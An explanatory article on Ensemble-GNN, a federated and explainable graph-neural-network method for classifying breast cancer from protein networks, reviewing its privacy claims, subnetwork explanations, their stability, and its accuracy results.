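# Federated, explainable graph learning for disease classification: the work of Andreas Holzinger, Bastian Pfeifer and Anna Saranti

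## Patient data that cannot be pooled, and what federated learning protects

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model across several sites, such as hospitals, that share model parameters or trained models but not their data. In 2023 a group around Andreas Holzinger, Bastian Pfeifer and Anna Saranti published two linked papers that use it to classify diseases from molecular measurements. *Ensemble-GNN* (Pfeifer, Chereda and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that splits a network of proteins into disease-related parts, trains a small model on each part and combines the predictions of all hospitals' models by vote. *Human-in-the-Loop Integration with Domain-Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Federated Deep Learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023) adds a way for human experts to inspect and change those parts.

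Clinical datasets are small, and modern laboratory methods worsen the problem by measuring so many variables per patient. Pfeifer and colleagues tested their software on 981 breast cancer patients with values for 8,469 genes each. With more than eight times as many genes as patients, a model easily learns patterns that occur only by chance in the sample. The remedy is data from more patients, which other hospitals have. For rare diseases, using other hospitals' data is often the only option, because no single clinic sees many patients. The EU counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than five people in 10,000, as Süwer, Mai and colleagues (2025) note in *A Privacy-Preserving Ecosystem for Developing Machine Learning Algorithms Using Patient Data*, which describes a trial at a Munich children's hospital.

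The simplest solution would be to copy all the records into one central database, but the law makes this difficult. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, a review from November 2025, names data protection and AI legislation in the EU and the United States as an obstacle to studies across several centres. Lack of trust is another obstacle. Pfeifer and colleagues point to recent data leaks and to public opinion, and Süwer and colleagues cite surveys in which parents were more reluctant to share their children's data than their own.

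### Two papers from one European project

*Ensemble-GNN* appeared in the journal *Bioinformatics* on 21 November 2023. It has nine authors, with Pfeifer, of the Medical University of Graz, listed first, Saranti fourth and Holzinger eighth. The paper about experts appeared in the proceedings of CD-MAKE 2023, a conference on machine learning and knowledge extraction, and lists Holzinger first, Saranti second and Pfeifer last. Biomedical papers usually list first whoever did most of the work, so Pfeifer probably contributed more to the software than Holzinger did.

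Both papers came out of FeatureCloud, a research project that the EU funded under grant 826078. *Privacy preserving federated machine learning and blockchaining for reduced cyber risks*, the project's page in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists them among its results, along with project reports on federated learning with graphs, ensembles of classifiers, explanatory interfaces for a human in the loop, and attacks and countermeasures. The partners included the universities of Marburg, Maastricht, Hamburg and Southern Denmark, the Technical University of Munich, the Medical University of Graz and a Romanian software company, according to Wolff, Matschinske and colleagues (2022), in *Federated machine learning for a facilitated implementation of Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*.

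FeatureCloud is also the name of the project's software platform, which Matschinske, Späth and colleagues (2023) describe in *The FeatureCloud Platform for Federated Learning in Biomedicine*. Each hospital installs a controller program, which runs applications from a shared online store inside sealed containers. An application trains on the local data and sends its model parameters through a relay server to one participant, the coordinator. The coordinator merges the parameters and sends the result back to all participants, and the cycle repeats if the algorithm requires it. The FeatureCloud team checks each application's source code for privacy leaks before it appears in the store for all users. In July 2023 Matschinske and colleagues listed 21 applications, including a graph-guided random forest but no graph neural network. Pfeifer and colleagues released Ensemble-GNN as a separate Python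 package and do not report running it on the platform.

Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022) had already argued, in *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler*, that doctors need medical AI that not only predicts well but also copes with missing and wrong information, complies with the law, and produces results and workings that an expert can follow. They also argued that existing conceptual knowledge can guide a model towards those goals. A map of known protein interactions is one example of such knowledge.

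### How one patient becomes a graph

Omics data are large-scale molecular measurements of a patient. They include gene expression, which is how actively cells read out each gene, and DNA methylation, which is the chemical tagging of DNA that helps switch genes on and off. On their own, such data are a long row of numbers, one per gene, that do not show which genes are related to each other.

Genes carry the instructions for proteins, and proteins work by binding to and acting on other proteins. A protein–protein interaction (PPI) network is a graph in which each node is a protein and each edge joins two proteins that are known to interact. Pfeifer and colleagues took their network from the public Human Protein Reference Database and mapped each patient's measurements onto it.

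All patients share one graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of proteins and E is the set of interactions between them. Patient i is represented by the pair (G, Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is a table with one row per protein and one column per kind of measurement, so patients differ only in the values attached to the nodes. With only gene expression, the table has one column; methylation would add another. The proteins p53 and MDM2 bind to each other, so an edge joins them in every patient's graph.

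A graph neural network (GNN) computes on such a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. It then reduces the results to a single prediction for the whole graph, such as the subtype of a tumour. Pfeifer and colleagues hope that models built on known biology "might be more interpretable" than standard ones. The graph's wiring is public and identical for everyone, so a patient's personal information lies only in the node values and the diagnosis.

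### What stays in the hospital and what leaves it

In Ensemble-GNN, each hospital keeps its patients' omics values and diagnoses and shares trained models. In the common form of federated learning, sites send parameters to a coordinator, who averages them into one model over many rounds. Here, each hospital fully trains its own set of GNNs, each on one disease subnetwork (a connected part of the PPI network that helps to tell patient groups apart), and then shares the finished models with all the other hospitals. Pfeifer and colleagues do not explicitly say that the hospitals also share the subnetworks, but they must in some form, because a hospital cannot run a model without knowing which proteins it takes as input.

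A single exchange gives a curious observer less information than a long series of updates, but every hospital receives every other hospital's models whole rather than averaged together. Each hospital also derives its subnetworks from its own patients, so even the list of proteins carries some information about them, though in a large group of patients it would reveal very little about any one person.

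Pfeifer and colleagues justify federated learning on legal grounds. They argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, and a 2016 EU directive on network security both push researchers and software makers to give hospitals complete control over the processing of patient data. They call federated AI "a promising approach toward GDPR compliance", but add that federated learning alone does not automatically fulfil all GDPR requirements. It also does not protect against attacks such as model inversion, in which someone infers features of the training data from the model.

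### Whether the system preserves privacy

The phrase "privacy preserving" appears in the title of the FeatureCloud project and in much of the writing around it. People use it to mean that raw data do not move, that whatever does move reveals nothing about patients, or that the processing is lawful. The Ensemble-GNN paper supports only the first of these claims.

Federated learning is designed to keep patient records in place. This is a real gain, because nobody has to build a central database that thieves could steal all at once. However, the researchers divided a public dataset among simulated clients, so they did not test how well the design protects records in real hospitals.

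Pfeifer and colleagues report neither adding protection against leakage nor trying to extract patient information from the shared models. Hannemann, Ewald and colleagues, in *Federated Learning on Transcriptomic Data* (2024), cite successful attacks on federated systems in general. Some reconstructed training data, and others established whether a given person's record was in the training set. If all the patients in a training set have cancer, learning that someone's record is in it reveals that they have cancer. Weilguny, Probul and colleagues, in *Fedflow* (2026), a paper about a tool that automates FeatureCloud, warn that updates and merged models could leak information, especially when cohorts are small. Small cohorts are also the reason for using federated learning, so the hospitals with the most to gain from it run the greatest risk. These papers don't show that anyone could recover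 a patient's data from an Ensemble-GNN model, but somebody would have to test this before a hospital could rely on it being impossible.

The legal claim is the hardest to settle. Jacquemin (2026) examines it under EU law in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, and puts the main duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data are processed. Both rules still apply when the data stay in place. Hospitals that plan a study with a research consortium may all be joint controllers, and in most cases they will still need a legal basis for the processing and a formal assessment of its risks.

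Whether a model is itself personal data depends on the case. Jacquemin reports that legal reviewers expect local models and updates often to count as personal data, but are much less certain about a merged global model. Ensemble-GNN's federated model is a collection of unmerged local models, so by this reasoning it is more likely to count as personal data than a merged model would be. However, the Court of Justice of the EU has held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people behind them, and a hospital that receives another hospital's model might be in that position. Jacquemin advises interpreting the rules cautiously, above all for rare diseases and small groups of patients. The evidence supports little more than the progress "toward" compliance that Pfeifer and colleagues describe.

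### What added protection costs

Keeping data apart can reduce accuracy even without added privacy protection. Matschinske and colleagues found that linear and logistic regression on FeatureCloud gave the same results as training on pooled data, and that other methods came close. Weilguny and colleagues found a gap when they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to recognise colorectal cancer from the gut microbes of 837 people in five cohorts. Each site trained its own trees and the platform combined them, much as in Ensemble-GNN. The federated forest's AUC was about 0.07 lower than that of a forest trained on the pooled data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither model had been tuned, so tuning might narrow the gap.

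The best-known additional protection is random noise added during training. Differential privacy formalizes this by limiting how much any one patient's record can change the probability of an outcome. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outcomes, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the trained model, and the more noise the procedure needs. In a small dataset each patient has more influence on the result, so the same guarantee requires more noise.

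Hannemann and colleagues tested how much noise gene-expression models tolerate. They used 12,029 blood samples from leukaemia patients and healthy people, and 6,931 brain cells of five types, and divided each set among five simulated clients. Each client added random noise to its model's parameters before sharing them. Without noise, the best models reached an AUC of about 0.98. All of them tolerated a little noise, but performance dropped sharply once the noise parameter reached roughly 0.07 to 0.085, and more rounds of training did not help. The team did not calibrate the noise to any value of ε, so the experiment shows how noise affects performance but not how much privacy it provides.

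Newer work on proteins has produced similar results. In *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared methods for telling cancer types apart in 1,207 samples with 9,101 proteins each. The versions with differential privacy did clearly worse than their own method, which builds a secret key into the model and slightly outperformed ordinary federated learning without protection. Because they were promoting a rival technique, they had no reason to get the best possible results from differential privacy. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) reports strong privacy with limited loss of accuracy and moderate overhead when sites switch between protections from one training round to the next. That work is not about medicine, and Ensemble-GNN has no rounds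 to switch between because it exchanges its models only once.

Encryption preserves accuracy but requires more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without reading them, but Zhang and colleagues describe the burden on computing, storage and communication as heavy. Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply it to graph networks in *FedGraphHE* and cut communication by about 25 percent compared with other encrypted methods. However, they tested it on citation networks and medical images, and the 25 percent figure does not show how much burden encryption would add to a hospital's unprotected system.

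Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of all the sites' parameters without seeing any site's own. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) rates its effect on accuracy as low, against medium to high for differential privacy, although hospitals have to manage keys and deal with sites that drop out. FeatureCloud includes a form of secure aggregation called additive secret sharing. Suppose three hospitals hold the numbers 5, 8 and 2. The first hospital splits its 5 into random pieces, say 11, −9 and 3, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their numbers. Each hospital adds up the pieces it holds and reveals only that subtotal. The subtotals add up to 15, the sum of the original numbers, and no hospital has seen another's number.

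Matschinske and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the method. With only two hospitals it is useless, because the coordinator can subtract its own number from the total to get the other hospital's. It handles only addition and multiplication. Traffic grows with the square of the number of sites, since every site sends a piece to every other, so three hospitals exchange six pieces and eight exchange 56. FeatureCloud leaves differential privacy and homomorphic encryption to each application's developers, and Matschinske and colleagues named building them into the platform as possible future work. In 2026 Weilguny and colleagues still described such protections as something an application can include.

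Secret sharing suits Ensemble-GNN poorly. It protects each model by revealing only the sum of all the models, whereas Ensemble-GNN shares each model whole so that it can vote. Hospitals could in principle keep their models and add up the votes in secret, but each hospital would then need the new patient's measurements, so patient data would have to be shared again. Adding noise to each model before sharing it would fit the design better. Pfeifer and colleagues report no such trial. With their 981 patients divided among three clients and a fifth set aside for testing, each model would have had only about 260 patients to learn from.

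## How Ensemble-GNN finds disease subnetworks and combines their votes

Ensemble-GNN finds disease subnetworks using GNN-SubNet, a package that Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger published in 2022. The software first trains a GNN on whole patient graphs, then identifies the proteins that model relied on and uses them to divide the network into subnetworks. Ensemble-GNN can then train a GNN on each subnetwork.

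### The two types of GNN

Ensemble-GNN offers two base learners, GIN and ChebNet. In a GIN (Graph Isomorphism Network), each layer updates every protein by adding its neighbours' values to its own. Janczak (2024), in *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the rule as follows:

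hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = MLP( (1 + ε) · hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Σᵤ hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ )

Here hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of numbers that describes protein v after layer k, the sum runs over v's neighbours u, ε is a number the model can learn, and MLP is a small conventional neural network. If ε is 0 and a protein with the value 2 has neighbours with the values 1 and 4, the MLP receives 7. Each layer carries information one step further, so the five layers that Pfeifer and colleagues used give each protein information from proteins up to five steps away.

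The model must give one answer per patient, so it then merges the numbers of all proteins into a single list. This step is called global pooling, and the default in GNN-SubNet's *Complete Documentation* is to add the numbers up. In a sum over thousands of proteins, a signal from ten of them is hard to detect. Pfeifer and colleagues suspect that this is why their GIN did badly on the whole network and much better on small subnetworks. They also suspect oversmoothing, which happens because every layer mixes neighbours' values, so after several layers the proteins become hard to tell apart. They say that only further experiments could show whether these explanations are right.

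ChebNet covers a wide neighbourhood in a single layer. Its basic operation is a filter that turns a patient's measurements x into new values y:

y = Σₖ θₖ Tₖ(L) x, for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

L is a rescaled graph Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the network's connections, and the θₖ are learned weights. The Tₖ are Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T₀ = 1, T₁ = z and Tₖ(z) = 2z·Tₖ₋₁(z) − Tₖ₋₂(z). Each multiplication by L moves information one step along the edges, so a filter with K terms reaches K − 1 steps. GNN-SubNet uses K = 10 by default, which reaches nine steps.

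Pfeifer and colleagues used one such layer, followed by one fully connected layer and no global pooling. The fully connected layer can give each protein's value its own weight, which works only because all patients share the same proteins in the same order. ChebNet was the more accurate base learner in their breast cancer tests, and researchers still use its filters for similar tasks. Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2026), for example, combine them with pooling that merges clusters of genes layer by layer. They use this to distinguish tumours from normal tissue and to identify the tissue a sample came from.

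### One mask for all patients

Once the GNN has learned to classify whole patient graphs, GNN-SubNet looks for the proteins behind its predictions. It adapts GNNExplainer, a widely used method from 2019 that explains one prediction at a time. GNNExplainer scales parts of the input by a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 and searches for a small part that is enough to preserve the prediction. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review that covers the method, *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* expresses the goal as maximising mutual information, which measures how much the chosen part reveals about the prediction:

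MI(Y, (Gₛ, Xₛ)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = Gₛ, X = Xₛ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Gₛ and Xₛ are the selected part of the graph and its features. H(Y) is fixed because the trained model no longer changes. Maximising the expression therefore means minimising the last term, the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only the selected part.

GNN-SubNet learns a single node mask for the whole dataset, because all 981 patients share one network and a separate explanation for each patient would not tell a hospital where to divide it. The mask starts as random scores, one per protein. GNN-SubNet draws a random sample of patients, multiplies each patient's measurements by the mask, runs the trained GNN on the result and adjusts the scores to preserve the GNN's predictions. It draws a new sample every 50 rounds so that the mask works for patients in general.

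Milchi (2024), in *Modified GNN-SubNet*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, sets out the mathematics. Let r be the list of raw scores and m = σ(r) the mask, where the sigmoid function σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. For one patient, the main objective is

minimise over r: − Σ꜀ 1[y = c] · log P(Y = c | G, X ⊙ m)

P is the probability that the trained GNN gives to class c given the masked measurements X ⊙ m. The term 1[y = c] equals 1 for the class y that the GNN predicted and 0 for every other class, so only the predicted class counts. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign gives a loss that is zero when the predicted class has a probability of 1 and rises as that probability falls.

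On its own, this objective would allow a useless mask that keeps everything. GNN-SubNet therefore adds two penalties, and the full loss is

loss = − log P(Y = y | G, X ⊙ m) + mean(m) + 0.1 · mean(H(m)), with H(m) = − m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

The first penalty favours low scores. The second is highest for scores of 0.5 and pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose a mask keeps every protein and the GNN gives its original prediction a probability of 0.95. The loss is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. A mask that keeps only a tenth of the proteins and lowers the probability to 0.80 has a loss of 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32, so the software would select it over the first.

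Milchi writes the entropy with the opposite sign and then subtracts it, which gives the same result. The documentation for another implementation, DGL's *GNNExplainer*, also adds both penalties. However, the loss curves in Milchi's thesis fall below zero, which this formula cannot produce if P is a true probability, so the code probably uses some other score in place of P.

### From scores to subnetworks

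The mask scores proteins, but the next step needs weights on the interactions between them. Pfeifer and colleagues do not say how they convert the scores into weights. A simple way would be to average the scores of the two interacting proteins, so an interaction between proteins with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would get a weight of 0.8.

A community detection algorithm then divides the weighted network into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Pfeifer and colleagues do not name their algorithm, but many, including the popular Louvain method, look for the division with the highest modularity:

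Q = (1/2W) · Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2W] · δᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between proteins i and j, dᵢ is the total weight of i's edges, W is the total weight in the network, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if both proteins are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2W is the weight expected between i and j by chance. A group raises Q when the edges between its proteins have more total weight than expected by chance.

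GNN-SubNet ranks the resulting communities by importance and reports the top one as its main finding. Ensemble-GNN trains a new GNN on each subnetwork it infers, using only the proteins in that subnetwork. Ensemble-GNN's guide, *Ensemble learning with graph neural networks for disease module discovery*, recommends ten iterations of the subnetwork search, although its examples run only one for speed or simplicity. An optional "greedy" step grows the ensemble. Afterwards, users can list the genes in each subnetwork and see how accurate each ensemble member was in training.

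### Voting within and across hospitals

To classify a new patient, each ensemble member predicts a class, and the ensemble chooses the class with the most votes. Voting helps when members make different mistakes. If five members were each right 70 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 84 percent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because members from the same hospital are trained on the same patients and tend to make the same mistakes.

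Joining the hospitals adds no new kind of calculation. The software collects the trained members of all clients into one large ensemble, and they all vote. Ordinary averaging, by contrast, gives more weight to clients with more samples. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning*, give the formula for the merged parameters in round r:

wᵣ = (1/n) · Σ꜀ n꜀ wᵣ꜀

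where wᵣ꜀ are the parameters from client c, n꜀ is its number of samples and n is the total.

Averaging the models would not work for Ensemble-GNN because each hospital finds its own subnetworks. If one subnetwork contains 38 proteins and another contains four, the fully connected layers of their ChebNets differ in size. GINs could match in size, but averaging them would make little sense if they had learned from different proteins. Collecting the models avoids this problem and takes only one exchange.

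The drawback is that the ensemble grows with each client. If ten hospitals contribute eight members each, every hospital must store and run 80 models, whereas an averaged model stays the same size. Each member also learns only from its own hospital's patients, and Ensemble-GNN combines the hospitals' knowledge only through the members' votes. With averaging, each client resumes training from parameters that already reflect everyone's data.

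Suppose three hospitals contribute five members, and the question is whether a patient's breast cancer belongs to the luminal A subtype:

| Hospital | Ensemble member | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | luminal A |
| A | A2 | luminal A |
| B | B1 | luminal A |
| B | B2 | other |
| C | C1 | other |

The federated model predicts luminal A by three votes to two. Hospital C's local model would have predicted "other", and hospital B's would have tied. Nobody has calibrated the votes as probabilities, so the 3–2 result does not mean a 60 percent probability of luminal A.

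Hospital C has one vote even if it has more patients than A and B together. If its network had split into three subnetworks whose models all voted "other", the result would have been four to three against luminal A. A hospital's influence thus depends on how many subnetworks it finds, rather than on how many patients it has, as in ordinary averaging. Pfeifer and colleagues mention weighting the votes as a possible improvement.

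The guide also sketches a second federated method, which shares neither data nor models. One hospital would propose a subnetwork, and another would test it on its own patients and, if it helped, train a model on it locally. This would reveal much less than sharing whole models, but the guide marks it as unfinished. The guide's four-hospital example of the existing method should be corrected before anyone copies it, because it divides the full dataset among the hospitals, including the patients it later uses for testing. Its accuracy figures will therefore be too high. Pfeifer and colleagues set the test patients aside first in their paper's experiment with a shared test set.

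### What the subnetworks explain

Pfeifer and colleagues argue that building the ensemble from disease subnetworks makes it more interpretable. A doctor can see which subnetworks voted for which class and look up what their genes do. That is more than most neural networks offer, but the doctor still can't see how each model in the ensemble weighed the proteins in its subnetwork.

The "disease subnetworks" this method finds do not necessarily cause the disease. The mask preserves the GNN's own predictions, right or wrong, so it shows which genes the model used. A tumour changes the activity of many genes that had no part in starting it, and those genes can be excellent predictors. A subnetwork may also reflect differences between tissues. Rajesh's *Evaluating the explainability of graph neural networks for disease subnetwork detection*, a third Delft project, describes how the kidney cancer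 data supplied with GNN-SubNet compare kidney tumours with a random mixture of other cancers. A subnetwork that separates these groups may simply distinguish kidney tissue from other tissue. In their preprint, *GNN-SubNet*, Pfeifer, Secic and colleagues (2022) used the more careful phrase "potential disease subnetworks".

*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that GNNExplainer's objective does not account for biological plausibility, so it can select interactions that are statistically useful but make no sense as a mechanism.

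Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared GNNExplainer with three other methods. They first planted known signals in artificial networks. When the signal was spread over a module of interacting proteins, GNNExplainer always ranked a true protein first but assigned only half of the total importance to the module. Two of the other methods, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, assigned it 72 percent. GNNExplainer looks for a part of the input that is enough for the prediction, and a few proteins can be enough, which is a weakness when the goal is to find whole modules.

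The team then applied the methods to a classifier trained on 1,222 breast cancer samples. GNNExplainer assigned little importance to the neighbourhoods of four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, while Integrated Gradients concentrated heavily on them. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on artificial networks, because the classifier may not have relied on those genes. Higgins and colleagues also tested ordinary GNNExplainer, whereas GNN-SubNet uses a version with a single mask for everyone. They treat the proteins that such methods highlight as hypotheses for further validation, and it seems right to treat Ensemble-GNN's subnetworks the same way.

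The breast cancer results also call for caution because the GIN that Pfeifer and colleagues trained on the whole network classified new patients barely better than chance. A mask computed from it therefore explains a model that had learned almost nothing that applies to new patients. The ensemble of GINs still performed far better, probably because the public protein network divides into sensible groups whatever the mask's scores, and the new GNNs learn from those groups. Comparing the results with those for subnetworks from an unweighted network would show how much the mask contributes, but they report no such comparison.

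### Ten runs on kidney cancer data

Milchi tested whether GNN-SubNet finds the same subnetwork when rerun on its kidney cancer data, using a network of about 4,780 proteins. Each of ten runs trained a new GIN, ran the explainer for ten iterations, detected communities and recorded the top one. The top subnetworks varied widely, and none was the group of eight genes that GNN-SubNet's developers had highlighted (EGR2, HOXA2, HOXB2, HOXB13, MEIS1, MEIS2, TEAD1 and TEAD4).

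Milchi also tried two modifications that learn a separate mask for each patient and then take the mean or median score of each protein. Each ranked the eight genes first in one of ten runs, and their results also varied widely. Across all three methods, the most common result was a set of 38 proteins, many of which help build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Milchi found studies linking some of the 38 to cancer, but this is modest support because researchers have linked a great many genes to some form of cancer.

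Some groups did recur, so the network's wiring may produce much the same communities each time, while small differences in the mask change which one ranks first. If so, the instability would harm Ensemble-GNN's predictions less than its explanations, because every subnetwork votes regardless of rank. Milchi's experiment does not test this. Rajesh, however, found different groups each time on artificial data, so the communities themselves may also be unstable.

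Milchi also measured the quality of the masks. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the GNN's prediction stays the same after random noise replaces the values that the mask marks as unimportant. GNN-SubNet's mean fidelity was about 0.86. Sparsity ranges from 0, when the mask spreads importance evenly over all proteins, to 1, when it picks out a single protein. GNN-SubNet's mean sparsity was about 0.04. In a network of 4,780 proteins, a mask that gave equal importance to 70 percent of the proteins and none to the rest would have about the same sparsity.

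Fidelity and sparsity need to be read together because a mask that keeps most of the input will usually preserve the prediction. Rajesh found that fidelity fell when she forced the mask to be more selective. Janczak obtained similar averages on the same kidney data, 0.88 for fidelity and 0.034 for sparsity, but he also noticed that some of his GINs predicted the same class for every patient. Noise can never change such a model's prediction, so any mask would score a perfect fidelity.

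Milchi attributes the varying results to the random scores from which each mask starts, and proposes fixing the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. The same data would then always give the same subnetwork, which is useful for checking code, but another seed could still give a different one. Milchi also suggests tuning the seed to find the best starting values, which risks selecting whichever result looks most convincing. Each run also trained a new GIN, so the mask's starting scores were not the only thing that changed between runs.

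Better classifiers would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GINs and two other types of GNN to distinguish kinds of random graph, including rewired versions of a human protein network. The models classified the graphs perfectly, but the importance that GNNExplainer assigned to features such as a node's number of neighbours changed substantially with the seed, the type of GNN and its settings.

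A proper stability test would repeat the whole procedure with many seeds and different samples of patients, and count how often each subnetwork appears. *KG-bench*, a benchmark for finding new uses for existing drugs, does part of this by resampling GNNExplainer's explanations 1,000 times to put confidence intervals on the importance scores. Federated learning allows another check with little extra work. Each hospital derives its subnetworks from different patients, so a subnetwork that several hospitals find independently deserves more trust than one that appears only once. Pfeifer and colleagues do not report how much the subnetworks from their three simulated clients overlapped.

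## How well Ensemble-GNN classified breast cancers

Pfeifer and colleagues tested Ensemble-GNN on gene-expression data from 981 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. The models had to distinguish the 499 patients with the luminal A subtype of breast cancer from the 482 with other subtypes. Luminal tumours carry many hormone receptors and generally have a better prognosis than the rest, as Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*.

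Researchers often assign these subtypes with PAM50, a classifier based on the activity of 50 genes. Pfeifer and colleagues do not say where their labels came from. If they came from PAM50 or a similar test, the models only had to learn an existing rule based on gene expression, which is easier than most predictions doctors need. Chereda and colleagues used a similar GNN and the same protein database to predict whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. Their model was right for 76 percent of 969 patients, compared with 59 percent for always predicting that the cancer would not spread.

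### Results without federated learning

The first experiment kept all the data in one place. Pfeifer and colleagues divided the patients into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged across the classes. A model that always predicted "luminal A" would score 0.50, while one that correctly classified 459 of the 499 luminal A cancers (92 percent) and 424 of the 482 others (88 percent) would score 0.90.

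| Method | Balanced accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no protein network | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| One ChebNet on the whole network (GNN-SubNet) | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Ensemble-GNN with ChebNet | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| Ensemble-GNN with GIN | 0.86 | 0.012 |
| One GIN on the whole network (GNN-SubNet) | 0.52 | 0.012 |

Dividing the network into subnetworks did not change ChebNet's accuracy. This is a reasonable result for a method whose main attraction is interpretability, since users get the subnetworks without losing accuracy. The division improved GIN's performance from near chance to a useful level, although it still fell short of the random forest. Pfeifer and colleagues think this is because GIN has difficulty learning from gene expression alone. In their earlier work, it had trained better when they added DNA methylation.

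### Why splitting the network helped GIN but not ChebNet

Pfeifer and colleagues suspect that global pooling and oversmoothing hurt the GIN's performance on the whole network. Their ChebNet has no global pooling and only one layer that mixes neighbours' values. A rough calculation shows how much pooling could matter. Suppose ten proteins are each one unit more active in luminal A patients, and every protein varies randomly between patients with a standard deviation of one unit. Adding up the values of all 8,469 proteins gives a difference of 10 between the groups, but the sum has a random standard deviation of √8,469, or about 92. In a subnetwork of 40 proteins containing those ten, the difference is still 10, but the standard deviation is only √40, or about 6. A real GIN transforms the values before adding them and could learn to ignore some of the noise, but with fewer than 900 training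 patients it may not learn this well.

Pfeifer and colleagues add that using the same network for every patient might make the problem worse, because only the measurements differ between patients. In many other graph-classification tasks, such as recognising types of molecule, the graphs themselves differ in size and shape, and the pooled sum reflects those differences.

Oversmoothing is a less convincing explanation, because GIN's five layers are usually enough to mix every protein with every other in a small subnetwork. It could still have contributed, since a mixture of ten related proteins might differ more between patients than a mixture of thousands.

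The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the base learners differ in layers, filters and pooling at the same time. Training a single-layer GIN, or a ChebNet with global pooling, would help. The ensemble of GINs also combined votes from several models, which can improve accuracy by itself, while the whole-network GIN was a single model.

### Results with three simulated hospitals

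For the federated experiments, Pfeifer and colleagues divided the patients at random into three equal clients and repeated the division five times. In one version, each client kept 20 percent of its patients for testing. In the other, the researchers first set aside a common test set and divided only the remaining patients. The averages were as follows:

| Base learner | Test patients | Local model | Federated model |
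|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Each client's own | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GIN | Common test set | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ChebNet | Each client's own | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ChebNet | Common test set | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Pfeifer and colleagues also list the GIN results for each of the five divisions. On the clients' own test patients, the federated model scored 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 higher than the local models. On the common test set, it scored 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10 higher. The gain varies a lot but is positive all ten times, so joining the ensembles very probably helps GIN on these data. However, the five divisions reuse the same 981 patients, so they are not independent confirmations.

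The evidence for ChebNet is weaker. Its gains are 0.02 and 0.01, reported without error bars or results for individual divisions. If the common test set contained a fifth of the patients, a gain of 0.01 amounts to about two people. Local ChebNets were already so accurate that other hospitals' models could add little. A harder task, such as predicting whether the cancer will spread, would give federated learning more room to help.

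Even the GIN gain could come from more patient data, more voting models, or both. The federated ensemble draws on three times as many patients as a local one and has roughly three times as many models. A hospital could train more models on its own data without any partners. Pfeifer and colleagues do not report trying this, so it is unclear how much of the gain required the other hospitals.

They also did not train a model on the pooled data using the same divisions, which would have shown how much keeping the data apart lowers performance. The nearest comparison is the first experiment, where Ensemble-GNN scored 0.86 with GIN and 0.90 with ChebNet. The federated scores are 0.01 to 0.03 lower. This may be partly because each model in the first experiment was trained on about 883 patients, while three clients that each held back a fifth of their patients trained on about 785 in total.

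The comparison also lacks a federated random forest. An ordinary forest equalled the best GNNs, so a federated one might have equalled the federated GNNs. Pfeifer and colleagues had the expertise to test one, since Anne-Christin Hauschild, who worked on Ensemble-GNN, was first author of a 2022 paper on federated random forests that they cite.

### Whether the protein network adds accuracy

The random forest scored 0.90 without any data on protein interactions. A forest and a GNN differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the protein network is useless. A better test is to keep the GNN and replace the real interactions with random ones. If accuracy stays the same, the model was not using the biological knowledge in the network.

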